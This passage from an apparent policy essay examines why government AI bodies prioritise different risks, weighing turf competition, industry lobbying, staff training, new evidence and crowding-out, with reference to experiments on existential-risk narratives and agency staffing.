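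It would help to separate the effects of turf from governments' wishes if a centre moved to a new host agency under the same government. The American order of June 2026 comes close, but the president changed the lead agencies and the list of dangers at the same time. A clearer case would be if Congress moved the Commerce centre to the Energy Department without changing its instructions. If the centre then gave more attention to the risks of nuclear and biological weapons, the new host would be the likely cause.

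### Industry influence

Companies could have produced some of the same changes. Kraus connects France's reversal to Mistral, a French AI developer founded in 2023. Cédric O, a co-founder and former minister for digital affairs, warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral".

Industry doesn't consistently push against attention to catastrophic risks, though. Developers' voluntary policies cover frontier risks better than most laws do, according to the forum scoring, and American developers supported the Commerce centre. Companies seem to object more to binding duties than to work on particular risks. If so, lobbying better explains why so many arrangements are voluntary than why one office works on bias and another on bioweapons.

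A change in legal powers would help show whether dependence on companies or competition for turf shapes the British institute's agenda. Suppose Parliament gave the institute the right to test any model before release. If dependence on companies had been shaping the agenda, staff should start to publish more criticism of developers' conduct. If turf had been, they should keep focusing on much the same dangers and try to stop a rival from getting the same right.

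### Training

Staff may simply look for the risks they were trained to look for. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of AI ethics and AI safety research. The ethics papers are mostly about the social effects of AI, such as biased algorithms and unfair treatment. Only the safety papers use terms for catastrophic risks and for hidden "backdoors" in models. An agency that recruits from one field will therefore tend to adopt that field's list of dangers, even if its leaders have no interest in expanding the agency.

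Training explains the pattern across bodies quite well. It fits the overlap between the British institute's work and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's. It also fits the prominence of loss of control in the report of the UN's scientific panel, whose members had little turf to defend.

Researchers who change jobs could show whether training or employer has more influence on which risks they study. If a safety researcher joined a telecoms agency, could choose any project and kept studying deceptive models, training would be the better explanation. If they soon began writing about network access, the employer would look more important. Neither result would prove a wish to defend turf, but the second would be consistent with one.

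Training and turf can also reinforce each other. Once an agency has hired 30 specialists in one danger, its managers have a reason to keep that danger on the agenda, and the specialists will sincerely agree with them.

### New evidence

Evidence has grown more for some AI risks than for others. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described only modest growth in the abilities relevant to loss of control. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity dangers, while the case for some future risks still rested on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. An office that followed this evidence would have ranked cybersecurity above loss of control even if it had no concern for turf.

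However, evidence can't explain why the G7 leaders stopped mentioning several dangers in 2025, when the evidence for them was getting stronger. It better explains the official warnings of 2026, many of which came shortly after Anthropic's Mythos model and the attacks by AI agents.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an outside review published a month before the British institute's letter, sounds calmer than the letter. It rates most components of loss of control as weakly plausible. But it reviews evidence for loss of control, whereas the institute's directors were warning about how quickly AI might improve, and they had seen unpublished tests. Like many research papers, the review also recommends more research on its subject.

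One way to separate the effect of evidence from that of turf is to compare the agendas of bodies with different jobs after an event they all know about. If evidence drives the agendas, they should become more alike. After the attacks of July 2026, Australian ministers, the UN human rights chief and the British prime minister all talked about AI systems acting on their own, but the American testing framework still covered only hacking. It will take another year or two of budgets and hiring to see whether agencies changed their work as well as their speeches.

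Earlier agendas also partly determine what evidence exists. Security agencies have tested computers for decades, so they quickly notice when AI makes hacking easier. Few public bodies have methods for detecting a slow concentration of power, and people can then take the absence of measurements as a sign that there is no danger.

News coverage provides a rough check on all of these explanations. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a language model labelled the risks in news articles, and about 3.5% of the labels were existential risks. News organisations have no mandate over AI to defend, and they profit from frightening stories. If they also give existential risks little attention, a similarly small share in official documents doesn't need a bureaucratic explanation.

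Governments' wishes explain more of the large shifts than any other single cause. Training better explains why bodies with similar governments choose different dangers, and evidence best explains the timing of the warnings in 2026. Competition for turf most clearly affects who gets the work. That can change which dangers receive attention, as it probably did in Washington, but the direction of the change depends on who wins. Premise 5 requires a consistent direction, and the cases don't show one.

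### Does one danger crowd out another?

Many arguments about slant assume that work on one risk takes attention away from another. A House of Lords committee assumed this when it concluded that fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports.

The claim needs more support than it usually gets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps. One common version is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draws attention away from current harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk brought in investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone paid less attention to discrimination.

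*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea on the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

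Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated the outcomes' likelihood and impact. Reading about existential threats raised the rating of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it slightly raised the capability rating for those too. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

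In the second experiment, however, participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the chance of false positives from testing many hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The title of their paper is therefore a little too confident, but a strong distraction effect looks unlikely. The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and a year of alarming news might affect people differently.

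A survey participant can become more worried about both extinction and discrimination, but an agency has to divide limited staff time between them. If five of an office's 20 testers study bias and the director moves three of them to deceptive models, only two are left to study bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

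Over several years, though, the number of testers can change. Suppose the government expands the office from 20 testers to 60 because of fears about deceptive models, and the number studying bias rises from five to nine. Bias has then fallen from 25% of the work to 15%. Critics who said it had lost priority would be right, and so would a director who said it had gained staff. Liu's study of job advertisements measures shares, so a rise in AI work always appears there as a fall in something else, even if the organisation is growing.

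Some work also serves more than one purpose. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Hung and colleagues used, put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from false or misleading information at about 13%. If they are right, a team that studies misinformation is working on both a near-term harm and a catastrophic risk. A better method for discovering what a model conceals could help investigators of both discrimination and deception.

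Senior officials' time is harder to expand than a budget. A ministry can hire more testers, but it has one minister, and a leaders' summit produces only a few pages on AI. Crowding out is therefore most likely near the top of government, where people choose the two or three dangers that will get a speech, a deadline or a new law. Within an agency, the best evidence of crowding out would be the hours staff spent on each risk before and after a new danger arrived, along with the total budget in both periods.
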